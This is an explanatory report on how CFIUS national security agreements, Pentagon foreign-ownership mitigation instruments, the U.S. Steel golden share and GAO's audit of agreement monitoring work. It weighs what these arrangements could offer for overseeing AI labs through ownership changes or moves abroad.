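# National security mitigation agreements after acquisitions as a model for overseeing AI labs

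## How a foreign acquisition comes to carry government conditions

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies, chaired by the Treasury, that reviews foreign investments in US businesses for national security risks. When the committee finds a risk, it can let the deal go ahead under a set of binding conditions called a mitigation agreement. A government agency then checks, often for years, that the companies meet those conditions. The most formal kind of mitigation agreement is a national security agreement, which is a contract between the companies and the government.

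These agreements are relevant to AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, because labs also take on investors, get sold and could move to another country. Anyone who wants a lab to keep its commitments through such a change has to decide who will check compliance, what access they will have, and what happens if the lab stops complying. CFIUS and the companies it deals with have worked on these questions for decades.

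### Which deals fall under review

The governing law is section 721 of the Defense Production Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. It covers only deals that involve a foreign person. The oldest category of covered deals is mergers, acquisitions and takeovers that could give a foreign person control of a US business. Control means the power to decide important matters at the company, "whether exercised or not exercised", so a minority stake can be enough. Latham & Watkins' *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2025), a guide for investors, explains that "foreign person" includes foreign nationals, governments and companies, and any entity that one of these can control, such as the US branch of a foreign parent.

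Review also covers smaller investments when the target works with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data and the investor gains access to nonpublic technical information, a board or observer seat, or a say in decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data. It can also cover purchases and leases of land near ports and military sites. It generally excludes purely passive stakes of 10 percent or less, ordinary loans, and "greenfield" investments, in which a foreign investor starts a new US business instead of buying one.

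### From filing to decision

Most filings are voluntary. The main exceptions concern the three sensitive fields just named. Parties must file when an investor that is at least 49 percent owned by a foreign government takes 25 percent or more of such a business, or when the target's critical technology would need US export authorization to reach the investor. CFIUS can also open a review of a deal that nobody filed, including one that closed long ago.

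The companies file either a declaration, a short form that the committee must answer within 30 days, or a full notice, which starts a 45-day review. Within the first 30 days of that review, the Director of National Intelligence delivers an analysis of the threat, which the committee considers along with vulnerability and consequence. CFIUS defines threat as the foreign person's intent and capability to do harm, vulnerability as how far the nature of the US business exposes it to harm, and consequence as what could follow for national security if someone exploited the vulnerability. The committee may clear a friendly investor's deal even when the company is very sensitive, or a hostile investor's deal for a company that isn't sensitive.

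The committee investigates a deal for up to 45 more days if it threatens national security and the risk remains unresolved. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*, the committee also investigates if a foreign government controls the deal or if the deal would put critical infrastructure under foreign control. It can add 15 days in extraordinary circumstances.

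Most negotiation over conditions happens at this stage. Under the executive order that governs the committee's work, an agency that wants conditions must first describe in writing the risk it sees and the measures it thinks are reasonably necessary. If the committee approves, a lead agency negotiates with the companies. When the deadline is close, the companies often withdraw the notice and refile it, which gives both sides more time.

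If no conditions would be enough, the committee can refer the deal to the President, who has 15 days to announce a decision. The President may suspend or prohibit the deal, or order the foreign buyer to sell what it has already bought. The President must first find credible evidence that the buyer might act to impair national security, and find that other laws, apart from the main emergency-powers statute, are inadequate to deal with the threat. Courts cannot review these findings.

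CFIUS imposes conditions on a minority of the deals it reviews, but conditions are more common than prohibitions. In its annual report for 2025, the committee counted 207 notices, of which it investigated 114. It cleared 15 with mitigation agreements or orders. Companies withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them, so the total counts some deals more than once. In seven cases, companies abandoned the deal because the committee could find no adequate conditions or because they would not accept the ones it proposed. Two cases ended in presidential orders.

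### How the power to set conditions grew

A 1975 presidential order created the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) to review investments that "might have major implications for United States national interests". CFIUS initially had no power over deals, and for its first years it did little more than monitor them. In 1988, Congress passed the Exon-Florio amendment, which allowed the President to suspend or prohibit a foreign takeover. The President delegated investigations under the amendment to CFIUS. The version in the U.S. Code (2006) gave the government 30 days from notification to begin an investigation and 45 more to finish it.

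The 1988 law contained no power to set conditions, but agencies wrote them anyway. Treasury officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the early agreements rested on the government's general authority to enter into contracts (*Foreign Investment in the U.S.*, 2024). Presumably companies signed because the President could otherwise block their acquisitions.

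The Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007 closed that gap by establishing the committee in statute and authorizing it to negotiate, impose and enforce conditions to mitigate a deal's threat to national security. Because the committee could now impose conditions, it no longer needed the companies to agree in every case.

The last large reform, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018, is known mainly for bringing non-controlling investments and real estate under review and making some filings compulsory, but its changes to mitigation matter more here. The government must now keep a plan for each agreement that specifies which agency will monitor compliance, how, and how often. Agreements bind "all successors and assigns" until they end by their own terms or the committee ends them, so selling the company does not remove its conditions. Congress also removed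 the word "intentionally" from the rule on reopening a cleared deal after a breach, so a material breach can now be enough even if it was unintentional.

### The test an agreement has to pass

Before 2018, the law required only that conditions rest on an analysis of the risk. Now the committee may agree to or impose conditions only if it determines that they resolve the national security concerns the deal poses. In deciding this, it must consider whether the conditions are "reasonably calculated" to be effective, to allow verification of compliance, and to enable effective monitoring and enforcement.

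GAO summarizes the statute as requiring agreements to be effective, verifiable and monitorable "over the long term". That last phrase is not in the statute, but it describes the practice fairly, since officials told the auditors that agreements generally have no end date. The committee's chair and the lead agency must review each agreement periodically and end or amend it if the threat no longer calls for it. There is also political pressure against open-ended agreements. Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026), a law firm's reading of the latest annual report, notes that the investment policy President Trump issued in February 2025 directs the administration to stop using overly complex and open-ended agreements for investments from foreign adversary countries.

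Passing this test is weak evidence that an agreement works, because the committee applies it before anyone has tried to comply. The committee is predicting how a company will behave under an owner it may not yet have, and whether the prediction comes true depends on later monitoring.

Congress allowed conditions in three situations:

- The committee can clear a deal subject to conditions that continue afterwards. This is the usual case, and the one with most to teach about long-term oversight.
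- It can place interim conditions on a completed deal while it, or the President, is still deciding. A buyer who already owns the company might, for example, have to stay away from certain data in the meantime.
- It can attach conditions when the parties abandon a deal, to make sure that the foreign investor really leaves and to deal with whatever it learned or acquired on the way.

CFIUS can act only on risk that arises "as a result of the covered transaction", meaning the risk that the foreign stake adds. If a company was already careless with its secrets when all its shareholders were American, a foreigner's purchase of shares does not give CFIUS general authority to reform it.

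### Why companies sign

Companies accept conditions, some of them expensive, mostly because a cleared deal has a safe harbour, meaning that, with narrow exceptions, neither the committee nor the President will review it again. The committee can reopen the case if a party gave it false or misleading material information or left out something material. It can also reopen the case after a material breach of the conditions, but only if the monitoring agency certifies the breach and the committee finds no other adequate remedy. Latham & Watkins adds that once CFIUS has cleared an investor's direct control of a company, that investor can generally buy more of its shares without new clearance.

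If a foreign acquisition was never cleared, the President can order the buyer to divest at any time. The Chinese company Suirui bought Jupiter Systems, a US business, in 2020, and the President ordered it to divest in 2025. Suirui did not comply, and the Justice Department sued. In January 2026 the President ordered HieFo, a Chinese-controlled company, to divest chip-making assets it had bought in 2024 from EMCORE, a New Jersey company. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that the risks CFIUS identified in that deal were access to EMCORE's know-how and the diversion of its indium phosphide chips away from the United States.

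Timing affects each side's bargaining power. Before closing, the buyer can still walk away and the seller still wants the money. After closing, as Kirkland & Ellis points out, the parties have little leverage, because unwinding a finished deal costs far more than accepting conditions would have. The previous owners may no longer be involved, which leaves the foreign investor with most of the risk.

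A blocked deal can also be renegotiated. President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in January 2025, but after the change of administration CFIUS reviewed the deal again and cleared it under a national security agreement. Kirkland & Ellis warns against treating the case as a template because of the lawsuits and unusual publicity around it. Still, it is a clear example of a company accepting government conditions rather than losing a deal.

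This leverage depends on the companies wanting something the government can withhold. A lab that is not selling any of its business to a foreign buyer does not need clearance, so CFIUS has nothing to offer it in exchange for signing an agreement.

### What the conditions are for, and where AI labs fit

GAO sorts the risks that agreements address into four groups. Supply risks include a foreign owner stopping sales to the US military or tampering with what it sells. Data risks concern access to sensitive information, such as Americans' health records. Proximity risks come from a foreign presence close to a military base or similar site. Technology transfer is the loss of know-how to a foreign power. In July 2026 CFIUS published a finer list of eight categories, which separates cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and product integrity.

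An AI lab's most obvious risk is technology transfer. Anyone who copies its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model. A presidential order of September 2022 already directs the committee to consider, as appropriate, whether a deal involves technologies fundamental to US leadership, and it lists artificial intelligence as one of them. But a lab can change owners or move in several ways, and the law treats them very differently.

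CFIUS exists to review foreign acquisitions and investments. It can review any deal that could give a foreign buyer control of the lab. For a smaller stake, its authority depends on the rights that come with the shares and on whether the lab's work meets the legal definition of a critical technology, which is based largely on export-control lists.

If the buyer is domestic, there is no foreign person involved and so nothing to review, however dangerous the lab's technology may be. A US fund under foreign control would still count as foreign. If the lab already carried conditions from an earlier foreign investment, these would also bind the new American owner, at least until officials concluded that the threat had gone. They might conclude this quickly after a fully domestic purchase.

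The statute covers a lab's move abroad least well. It applies to acquisitions, investments, real estate deals and changes in an investor's rights. On a plain reading, a lab does none of these things if it keeps its owners and takes its researchers, computers and model weights to another country. The committee might gain jurisdiction if the lab moved by merging into a foreign company or selling its US assets to one, or if the parties had structured the move to evade review.

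The conditions also differ in what they are meant to achieve. Security conditions restrict who may access a company's data, technology or model weights, while safety conditions set requirements for how AI models are tested, monitored or released. For example, an order to keep a foreign parent's engineers out of the servers that hold the weights is a security condition, and a duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release is a safety condition. A lab could comply fully with the security condition and still release a model that helps its users build weapons.

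Nearly all the sample measures the committee has published concern security. None of the eight risk categories covers the testing or release of AI models as such. The closest is product integrity, which is meant to ensure that products keep their required quality and performance, and its sample measures include source code reviews and testing. But that category addresses the risk that a foreign actor will degrade a product that national security missions depend on. Legally, a threat means the intent and capability of a foreign person, so an unsafe model from an American lab under American owners would not qualify. To get a safety condition through CFIUS, an agency would probably have to argue that the foreign owner made the danger worse, for instance by planning to cut the lab's testing staff, and that the result would harm national security.

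## What the agreements require: boards, officers, monitors and inspection

Someone has to check that a company meets its conditions, whether they concern security or safety. Mitigation agreements mainly give this job to directors, company officers, outside firms that review the company's work, and government inspectors with a right to enter. Some agreements specify in detail who picks these people and what they may do. That detail shows only how the oversight was designed, because a director can have strong powers on paper and never use them.

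CFIUS does not publish the agreements it signs. Auditors have read some, and a few companies have disclosed theirs to investors. The fullest public texts come from a related Pentagon program for defense contractors, which uses many of the same measures.

### What auditors found in 19 agreements

For its 2024 audit, GAO read 19 mitigation agreements. Seventeen required the company to hire compliance staff who met specific criteria, and 16 gave the government a right of access and inspection. Eleven required specific policies or procedures. Only eight required the company to hire an outside firm as a monitor or auditor.

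GAO used the 19 agreements as illustrations and warns that the results cannot be generalized to other CFIUS agreements. Treasury officials told the auditors that they tailor each agreement to its deal. Even basic safeguards are optional, since three of the 19 agreements had no inspection clause and eleven had no outside firm. In those eleven, the monitoring agencies (the CFIUS members responsible for checking each agreement) had to rely largely on their own work and on what the company's staff told them.

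The required policies mostly concern information. One agreement required the US company to write a communications policy stating what it could share with its foreign acquirer. Another called for a security plan to keep a foreign parent out of systems that held protected data. The company drafts these policies, and the monitoring agencies can demand changes.

The common terms that CFIUS lists publicly are similar. They include board-level oversight, access controls, limits on the investor's rights, incident reporting, compliance personnel and third-party monitors. CFIUS also expects companies to train the relevant staff and make sure the controls actually operate.

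### Security officers and security directors

A security officer is a government-approved employee who manages compliance day to day. The officer carries out the required policies and reports actual or suspected breaches to the monitoring agencies. The company nominates a candidate, and the agencies interview the candidate before approving the appointment. One agreement in GAO's sample gave the company 14 days to nominate a resident US citizen with no other nationality who could qualify for a Secret-level clearance.

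A security director does the corresponding job on the board, making sure the company's strategic decisions are consistent with the agreement. The company again nominates the director, subject to the agencies' approval.

Momentus, a space company with Russian investors, signed a national security agreement with the Departments of Defense and the Treasury, which acted as monitoring agencies. Law Insider's *National Security Agreement* (2021) reproduces the opening of the contract. Two Russian nationals signed in their individual capacities, so the agreement bound people as well as companies. Momentus announced that its co-founders had fully divested and that it would have to hire for oversight positions and appoint a CFIUS-approved director.

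The Pentagon's agreements give more detail on pay, dismissal and duties. BETA Technologies' *Security Control Agreement* (2025) is a complete example. BETA builds electric aircraft in Vermont, and a subsidiary of Qatar's sovereign wealth fund owns just under 4 percent of its shares. The agreement requires at least one "outside director", a government-approved US citizen whose role resembles that of a CFIUS security director. CFIUS's own terms may differ, but the BETA agreement shows what an agency can get a company to sign.

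Outside directors must put the US national interest ahead of the interests of the company and its shareholders whenever they conflict. Ordinary directors don't have to rank their duties this way. ISI Defense, a firm that advises defense contractors, says this double duty is the source of friction with the rest of the board.

BETA's shareholders can vote to remove an outside director, but the removal takes effect only after the Pentagon's security agency states in writing that it does not object and has approved a successor. The company must give at least 20 days' notice. However, it can remove an outside director at once to prevent a possible violation of law or "actual or possible damage to the Company", as long as it tells the agency by the time of removal. This exception is large, because a company in a dispute with its outside director could probably describe the dispute as possible damage.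 This is a practical concern, since at least one company under a CFIUS agreement has dismissed its independent directors.

Pay is another weak spot because the Qatari investor can have a say in the pay of the people who guard against it. A board committee reviews what BETA's senior officers and directors earn, including the outside directors. If the investor has a representative on the board, the committee must include one, along with at least one outside director.

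The board cannot reach a quorum without at least one outside director, so if there is only one, the board cannot act in that person's absence. Outside directors can also refuse most visits between the company and the foreign investor. They have no general veto over business decisions, and the American owners can appoint enough other directors to outvote them.

The security officer's counterpart in this program is the facility security officer. The company appoints and employs this person but cannot remove them without the consent of the outside director who chairs the board's security committee. The officer can approve routine business visits and reject any request that arrives late or lacks enough information. These powers are useful for controlling contact with the owner, but they don't extend to the company's products or strategy.

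### The board's security committee

Under the Pentagon's program, a permanent board committee called the government security committee is responsible for security. Its members are the outside directors and any company officers on the board who hold security clearances. At BETA, the foreign investor's representatives cannot join. The committee must keep the company's security policies in force, and the facility security officer is its main adviser.

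The committee's strongest powers are over BETA's dealings with its foreign owner. BETA cannot sign a commercial contract with the Qatari investor or its affiliates unless a majority of the committee approves. The committee also writes the rules for electronic communication between the two sides and keeps minutes for the government to inspect.

The company pays the committee's members, and the government does not sit on it. The Pentagon has leverage through its approval of the outside directors, the personal certificates that every member signs each year, and a yearly meeting where officials and the committee review breaches and problems. The chief executive and the committee's chair must also send the government an annual report describing every act of noncompliance, "whether inadvertent or intentional". The report depends heavily on candor, because officials learn of a hidden breach from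 it only if someone inside the company has found the breach and decided to include it.

### Outside monitors, auditors and government inspectors

A third-party monitor checks compliance continuously and reports to the monitoring agencies. A third-party auditor examines whether the company complied over a defined past period. In one of the agreements GAO read, the company had to replace certain software, and a monitor reviewed the replacement on site and reported on it periodically. Another agreement required an initial audit and let the agencies demand further audits every year.

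The company hires and pays both kinds of firm. The monitoring agencies can reject a nominee and comment on the work plan, but the contract is between the company and the firm, and the company could presumably end it unless the agreement forbids that. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, because their clients pay them. Government approval at the start reduces the risk that a company will pick a pliant firm, but it does less to prevent a firm from becoming pliant later to keep the work.

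As GAO describes their roles, monitors and auditors cannot stop a company from doing anything. They produce information, and an agency has to act on it. A third party monitored Momentus throughout its agreement, and the company credits that monitoring with building "a record of performance". The government ended the agreement after about two and a half years. This is some evidence that monitoring can help a company get released from its agreement, although it comes from the company that benefited.

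Inspections let the government check compliance for itself. Under a typical clause, officials can enter facilities, examine records and systems, and interview staff. They may bring specialists from their agencies, such as Navy engineers, Army chemists or Energy Department physicists, to judge technical compliance. After one visit, officials told the company to update a required policy and its training.

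Inspectors usually agree on an agenda with the company before they arrive, so the company has some warning of what they will look at. Visits also take time, and agencies give priority to companies with complex agreements, serious risks or a poor compliance history. An agency with the right to inspect at any time may therefore inspect very rarely. How often agencies visit depends on their staffing, which the agreements do not set.

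### The Pentagon's five instruments

A company that needs access to classified information must follow a second set of rules if it has a significant foreign owner. The Pentagon calls this risk foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). The rules are in 32 CFR Part 117. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) administers them for the Pentagon and publishes templates.

FOCI reviews run in parallel with CFIUS reviews but are legally separate. BETA's agreement specifies that CFIUS mitigation does not count as FOCI mitigation. The FOCI program also has a narrower purpose, which is to determine whether a foreign interest could reach classified information or disrupt classified contracts.

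DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* describes five instruments for dealing with foreign ownership, ranging from a simple declaration to the near-complete removal of the foreign owner from the company's affairs.

| Instrument | Foreign owner's position | Change to the board | Who votes the foreign shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Too few votes to elect a director | None | The owner |
| Security control agreement | A right to board representation, but no control | At least one outside director | The owner |
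| Special security agreement | Ownership or effective control | Outside directors outnumber the owner's representatives | The owner |
| Proxy agreement | Ownership or effective control | Government-approved proxy holders join the board | The proxy holders |
| Voting trust | Ownership or effective control | Government-approved trustees join the board | The trustees, who also hold legal title |

Under a board resolution, the directors name the foreign shareholder, state how many shares it holds and certify that the shareholder can be kept away from classified information. They repeat the certification every year. DCSA gives the example of a British national who holds 10 percent of the votes and has no right to a board seat. A Danish corporation with 25 percent of the votes and a board seat would require a security control agreement instead.

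The important distinction is between a special security agreement and a proxy agreement, because the same majority owner might be able to use either, as long as DCSA accepts the choice. A special security agreement lets the owner keep a direct voice in running the business, but the company may need a formal finding that its access to the most sensitive categories of information, such as top secret material, is consistent with the national interest. Under a proxy agreement or voting trust, the owner gives up its vote in exchange for the company having no such limit on its access to classified work.

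Sources disagree about which instrument is the most severe. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, ranks the proxy agreement as the most intrusive, above the voting trust. DCSA calls the two substantially identical, except that under a voting trust the trustees also take legal title to the owner's stake. The voting trust looks more severe because the owner loses title as well as votes, but day-to-day control is the same under both.

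People in these roles must be resident US citizens with security clearances and no earlier involvement with the company, its affiliates or the foreign owner. An exception lets people already serving under a mitigation agreement continue. DCSA can also consider how many other boards a candidate sits on, which matters because an outside director with too many seats has little time for each.

The FOCI rules also cover foreign influence that does not come from owning shares. If a contractor depends on foreign loans or income, the government can ask it to change the loan terms, resolve problem debt or find other sources of income.

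### What a foreign owner keeps under a proxy board

Leonardo DRS, a defense electronics company listed on Nasdaq, has a proxy board. The Italian defense group Leonardo owns about 72 percent of DRS through a US holding company, and the Italian government owns about 30 percent of Leonardo. Leonardo DRS's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, includes the proxy agreement that the Pentagon approved in March 2025.

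At least five proxy holders vote the shares held by the Italian group Leonardo "as if they were the absolute owners". They elect the board, on which they must hold at least half the seats. They choose the chief executive and up to three other directors, all from candidates the owner proposes. If anyone from the group tries to influence them in a way the agreement does not allow, the proxy holders must report it to DCSA immediately.

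The owner still appoints the proxy holders. DCSA must approve new ones, but the 2025 agreement lets the owner reappoint a serving proxy holder without new approval. Terms last three years, so a proxy holder who wants another term depends on the owner to grant it. The owner has much less freedom to remove a proxy holder during a term. It can do so for gross negligence or willful misconduct after notifying DCSA, but for violating the agreement only with DCSA's permission. The company pays the proxy holders an amount the owner approves, and nobody can cut it during their tenure.

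The proxy holders' duties have the same order of priority as those of BETA's outside directors, with the US national interest first. The proxy holders must also protect the owner's legitimate economic interests, and the owner can ask DCSA to remove them if they fail to do so.

DCSA's template lists five kinds of decision for which proxy holders need the owner's approval: selling a substantial part of the company's assets, pledging its stock, merging or reorganizing, dissolving the company, and filing for bankruptcy. The Leonardo DRS agreement leaves the owner with considerably more. Without the owner's written approval, the proxy holders cannot:

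- buy or sell a business or other assets outside the ordinary course for more than 2 percent of the previous year's revenue, or 5 percent for all such deals in a year
- take on debt beyond the target in the company's operating plan
- sell or license defense-related patents and technology outside the normal course of business
- merge, reorganize or dissolve the company, or file for bankruptcy

The owner can also initiate these actions. The proxy holders have agreed to do what is necessary to authorize one if the owner requests it in writing, as its agreements and policies require, and the action is lawful. So a proxy board controls how the company operates, while the owner keeps much of the power over what happens to the company as a whole. The owner could still sell or break up the business, subject to export controls, any new CFIUS review and the Pentagon's power to withdraw the clearance.

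The owner also receives financial information, including budgets, quarterly results for each line of business, and material on dividends and major investments. Leonardo DRS follows many of the Italian group's general corporate policies. These arrangements don't show that the proxy board works badly, but "independent board" describes it only loosely, because the owner names the board's key members, reads the accounts and decides on large deals.

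The filing also shows that Leonardo DRS waited about four years for the Pentagon to approve the final version of its proxy agreement. The company had operated under an interim version since February 2021, so protections were in place. But a government that needs years to settle the text of an agreement may struggle to oversee a company whose technology changes every few months.

### Visits, networks and shared services

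Most of the daily work under these agreements concerns contact between the company and its owner. The BETA and Leonardo DRS agreements both count a meeting anywhere in the world as a visit, and the companies' security committees can choose to count video and telephone calls too. A designated outside director or proxy holder must approve each visit in advance, based on a written request that explains its purpose. People from the two sides can meet socially without permission but must file a report afterwards. DCSA must also approve any visit longer than 30 consecutive business days, and visits that total more than 200 days in a year.

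BETA's facility security officer can approve routine visits about matters such as inventory, accounting or sales. Leonardo DRS has no such category, so a proxy holder has to consider every visit.

An electronic communications plan governs contact over networks. The company must draw a detailed diagram of the networks it shares with the owner and those it has closed to the owner, and must describe its firewalls, remote administration and server separation. The plan should stop classified and export-controlled information from leaking and stop the owner from using calls and emails to influence classified work. DCSA requires a completed plan within 45 days after the parties sign the mitigation agreement. This would probably be the most relevant plan for an AI lab, since someone with access to the right server can copy model weights over a network.

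Shared services are harder to control because they are often cheaper and sensible for business reasons. The agreements put them in an affiliated operations plan, with different rules for different kinds of sharing:

- Employees who work for both sides need DCSA's approval in advance. So do most services that one side provides to the other outside a normal commercial contract.
- An outside supplier, such as a law firm or an IT provider, can serve both sides if the security committee approves. The committee must tell DCSA within ten days, and DCSA can order it to reverse the decision.
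- If the company uses the owner's technology on a classified contract, it must notify the agency that awarded the contract.

Two other plans deal with physical access. A technology control plan sets out measures such as badges, escorts and separate work areas for people without authorization. A facilities location plan shows where the two sides have their offices, because they generally may not share premises. At Leonardo DRS, the Italian group needs the security committee's approval to recruit the company's staff directly, because it could otherwise gain knowledge by hiring the people who have it.

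These plans are more concrete than directors' general duties, so they are easier to check. An inspector can compare a network diagram with the actual network, or a visitor log with building records. But the plans deal almost entirely with the boundary between the company and its owner, and do not address whether the company's own decisions are prudent. Plans for an AI lab's safety would need quite different contents.

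### Penalties, expiry and new owners

If BETA commits a material breach, the government can end its classified contracts or transfer them to another contractor at BETA's expense. It can also revoke the company's clearance, bar it from all federal contracts, or restrict visits by the foreign investor. Officials and employees who lie to the government could face prosecution. Nearly all the penalties in the agreement take away government business, which may put a defense contractor out of business, but a lab that earned most of its money from commercial customers could keep operating despite the losses.

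The Pentagon also makes the final decision on how to interpret the agreement, and BETA must ask DCSA if it is unsure whether an activity is allowed. The Pentagon has also reserved the right to add security safeguards that the agreement does not mention. These clauses let the government respond to new technology without renegotiating the whole agreement, but they leave the company with little certainty about its obligations.

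The Pentagon's agreements have a standard term of five years, unlike most CFIUS agreements. BETA's agreement continues in 30-day periods after that until the parties sign a new one, so the protections do not lapse if negotiations run late. DCSA can end the agreement earlier if the company no longer needs a clearance, or if a buyer without foreign ties acquires it.

A contractor with a clearance must notify the government when it begins negotiating a takeover by a foreign buyer, and must submit a plan for mitigating the foreign influence. It can usually keep its clearance while it negotiates in good faith, unless classified information appears to be at risk. A similar notice requirement for AI labs would give their overseer time to act before a sale closed.

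### The golden share in U.S. Steel

Unlike with the agreements above, the penalty for breaching the agreement on Nippon Steel's 2025 purchase of U.S. Steel is a ban on the purchase itself. President Trump kept his predecessor's prohibition but added an exception. The White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* prohibits the purchase unless the companies sign a national security agreement and "remain in compliance thereafter".

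The companies announced some of the terms on June 18, 2025 (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025, *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*). They did not release the agreement itself, according to Levy (2025, *Nippon Steel's takeover of U.S. Steel is done*). But some of the government's rights appear in U.S. Steel's certificate of incorporation, the public document that sets out a company's basic rules.

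The certificate creates a special "golden share" for the government. S&P Global reports that the share carries a right to appoint one director. Certain company decisions also require written consent from President Trump or his designee while he is in office, and from the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time. The company's filings, quoted by Spotlight PA (2025), name Donald J. Trump personally. The White House replied that the share belongs to whoever is president, but the quoted text does not expressly give later presidents that consent right.

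The consent requirement covers moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, changing the company's name, reincorporating abroad, closing factories, and transferring production or jobs out of the country, according to terms published by the commerce secretary (Fortune, 2025). MarketBeat also lists capital commitments and acquisitions of competing businesses. Most of these are ordinary commercial decisions that a security director would have no power to block.

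On November 20, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025) named the people who would use these powers. William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, received the consent rights, and David Shapiro, chief counsel of a Commerce Department office, became the government's director. The companies had said this seat would go to an "independent" director when they announced the deal. Shapiro is independent of Nippon Steel, but he is a government employee and holds the seat only while he works for the government, unless the President decides otherwise. The agreement also requires a majority of the board to be US citizens, and U.S. Steel's *Newsroom* announced such a board in July.

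Governments in Britain, Brazil and China have long used golden shares, but their use in a CFIUS case seems to be new. David Plotinsky, a former US official, told S&P Global that he knew of no earlier example of a company issuing stock to the US government. He understood the share as a way to put a director on the board without taking a real stake in the company.

The government has already used the share. In September 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the administration had blocked the company's plans for its plant in Granite City, Illinois. This is better evidence than the certificate alone because it shows that officials were willing to use the veto and that it affected a real decision. But this is one case, and closing a steel plant is hard to hide, whereas a lab could break a promise about testing or access to its models without anyone outside noticing.

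For AI labs, the most interesting veto is over moving abroad, where CFIUS's authority is weakest. A similar clause in a lab's certificate of incorporation could require government consent before the lab moved its headquarters or reincorporated. The clause would have to name model weights and research staff explicitly, since a lab could move both without moving its headquarters. The government would also need an occasion to demand the clause, such as the foreign purchase of U.S. Steel.

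## What audits and yearly figures show about monitoring

Most public evidence on how closely officials monitor these agreements comes from GAO's April 2024 audit and the statistics CFIUS reports to Congress each year.

### How the audit worked

The auditors chose the Treasury and the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Justice from among the committee's member agencies, based on how many mitigation agreements each managed. They read the agencies' internal guidance, interviewed officials, and analyzed Treasury data on agreements that were active or ended between 2000 and 2022. They also collected staffing estimates for fiscal years 2013 to 2022 and read the 19 agreements described earlier. Then they compared the agencies' procedures with federal standards for internal control and for cooperation between agencies.

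In this audit, GAO examined the government's work and did not set out to check whether any company had kept its agreement. The audit is therefore strong evidence about workload and procedure but weak evidence about compliance. Much of it also relies on what officials said about their own work. Their admission that they missed their own targets is believable because it is embarrassing, but an agency that wants a bigger budget also has a reason to say it is short of staff.

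The public version leaves out the information Treasury considered sensitive, including how many agreements each agency handles, how many staff monitor them, and how many letters the agencies sent to companies about possible violations. The number of letters would have been the closest thing to a count of suspected breaches.

### Agreements pile up

At the end of 2000, about five mitigation agreements were active. By the end of 2022 there were almost 230, roughly four times as many as ten years earlier. Treasury officials attributed the growth to the 2007 and 2018 laws and to a rise in the number of deals companies filed. But the total would probably have risen even if the number of deals had stayed steady, because most agreements have no end date, so each year's new agreements add to the number that must be monitored.

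The total has fallen slightly since 2023. The table's year-end totals come from GAO, the trade newsletter WTTL, the law firm Pillsbury and CFIUS. MLex (2026) collected the terminations, and the clearances come from *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Dechert.

| Year | Agreements and conditions active at year end | Ended during the year | Notices cleared with mitigation |
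|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Almost 230 | 16 | 41 of 286 |
| 2023 | 246 | 15 | 35 of 239 |
| 2024 | 242 | 25 | 16 of 209 |
| 2025 | 234 | 23 | 15 of 207 |

These totals imply that CFIUS added about 21 agreements and conditions in 2024 and about 15 in 2025. Terminations fell slightly in 2025, so the larger drop in the total that year came from adding fewer new ones. At 23 terminations a year, the committee would need about ten years to end the existing 234, even if it added no more.

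Officials may consider ending an agreement if the foreign buyer sells its stake, or if the company stops making the technology that the agreement protects. One of the agreements that GAO read replaced an earlier one after the company changed owners and CFIUS reviewed it again.

### Too few people for the caseload

Pentagon officials want each case officer to handle no more than about 15 agreements, but each was handling about 27 when the auditors asked. The Pentagon also aimed for one or two site visits per agreement per year, which at that caseload would mean 27 to 54 visits a year for each officer. It did not have the staff for this, so it had to choose which companies to visit. Treasury officials thought visits should generally happen at least once a year, but for many agreements they managed about one every three years.

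The shortage also affected which agency did the monitoring. Energy officials said they sometimes declined to lead on agreements in their own area of expertise because they lacked staff, and left the job to a better-staffed agency with a comparable interest. Hiring is slow because new staff need security clearances.

Some agreements take much more work to monitor than others. For an agreement that protects the supply of a product, officials may only have to confirm that the company still makes it. Agreements that protect data usually contain technical restrictions that someone has to understand and test, so the Pentagon hired a cybersecurity expert to review companies' data policies. An agreement with an AI lab would almost certainly be this more demanding kind, because its main purpose would be to control access to model weights and research.

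Monitoring takes the most work at the start, when the company nominates its security officer, drafts its policies and hires outside firms. Many agreements give the agencies a fixed period to review these proposals. According to Pentagon officials, an agency that misses the deadline can lose its chance to approve or reject them. An overloaded agency could therefore spend years depending on reports from a security officer it would have rejected.

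Treasury responded by planning to roughly double its monitoring staff by the end of fiscal year 2024, partly so that it could rely less on third-party monitors. GAO criticized Treasury for estimating how many people it needed without first assessing its needs, and for not telling the other agencies about the plan. Pentagon officials thought the whole committee should decide whether to use monitors less, which is reasonable, since all the agencies use the monitors' reports.

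Treasury did hire more staff for its CFIUS program, which grew from the equivalent of 88 full-time employees in fiscal 2023 to 122 in fiscal 2024, according to budget figures reported by MLex. Those figures cover the whole program, including people who review new deals.

### No agreed way to punish a breach or end an agreement

When an agency suspects a breach, it gathers information from the company, any outside monitor and other parts of the government. It may send the company a letter setting out the facts. The agencies responsible for the agreement can then work out a plan with the company to fix the problem, for example with more training or tighter internal controls, without asking the rest of the committee. Every committee member must agree to a fine.

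Treasury published guidelines in 2022 on the factors CFIUS weighs when it considers a fine, but they do not explain how members should settle a disagreement, how long each step should take, or which officials have to approve. Officials told GAO that without a documented process they struggled to reach consensus, which used up staff time and delayed the response to violations. Delay is a particular problem when technology has been stolen, because a late fine does not recover it.

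The committee also had no documented process for ending agreements. Officials did not know what evidence would justify ending one, and requests typically took many months. Meanwhile, agreements that no longer served a purpose took up time needed for riskier ones.

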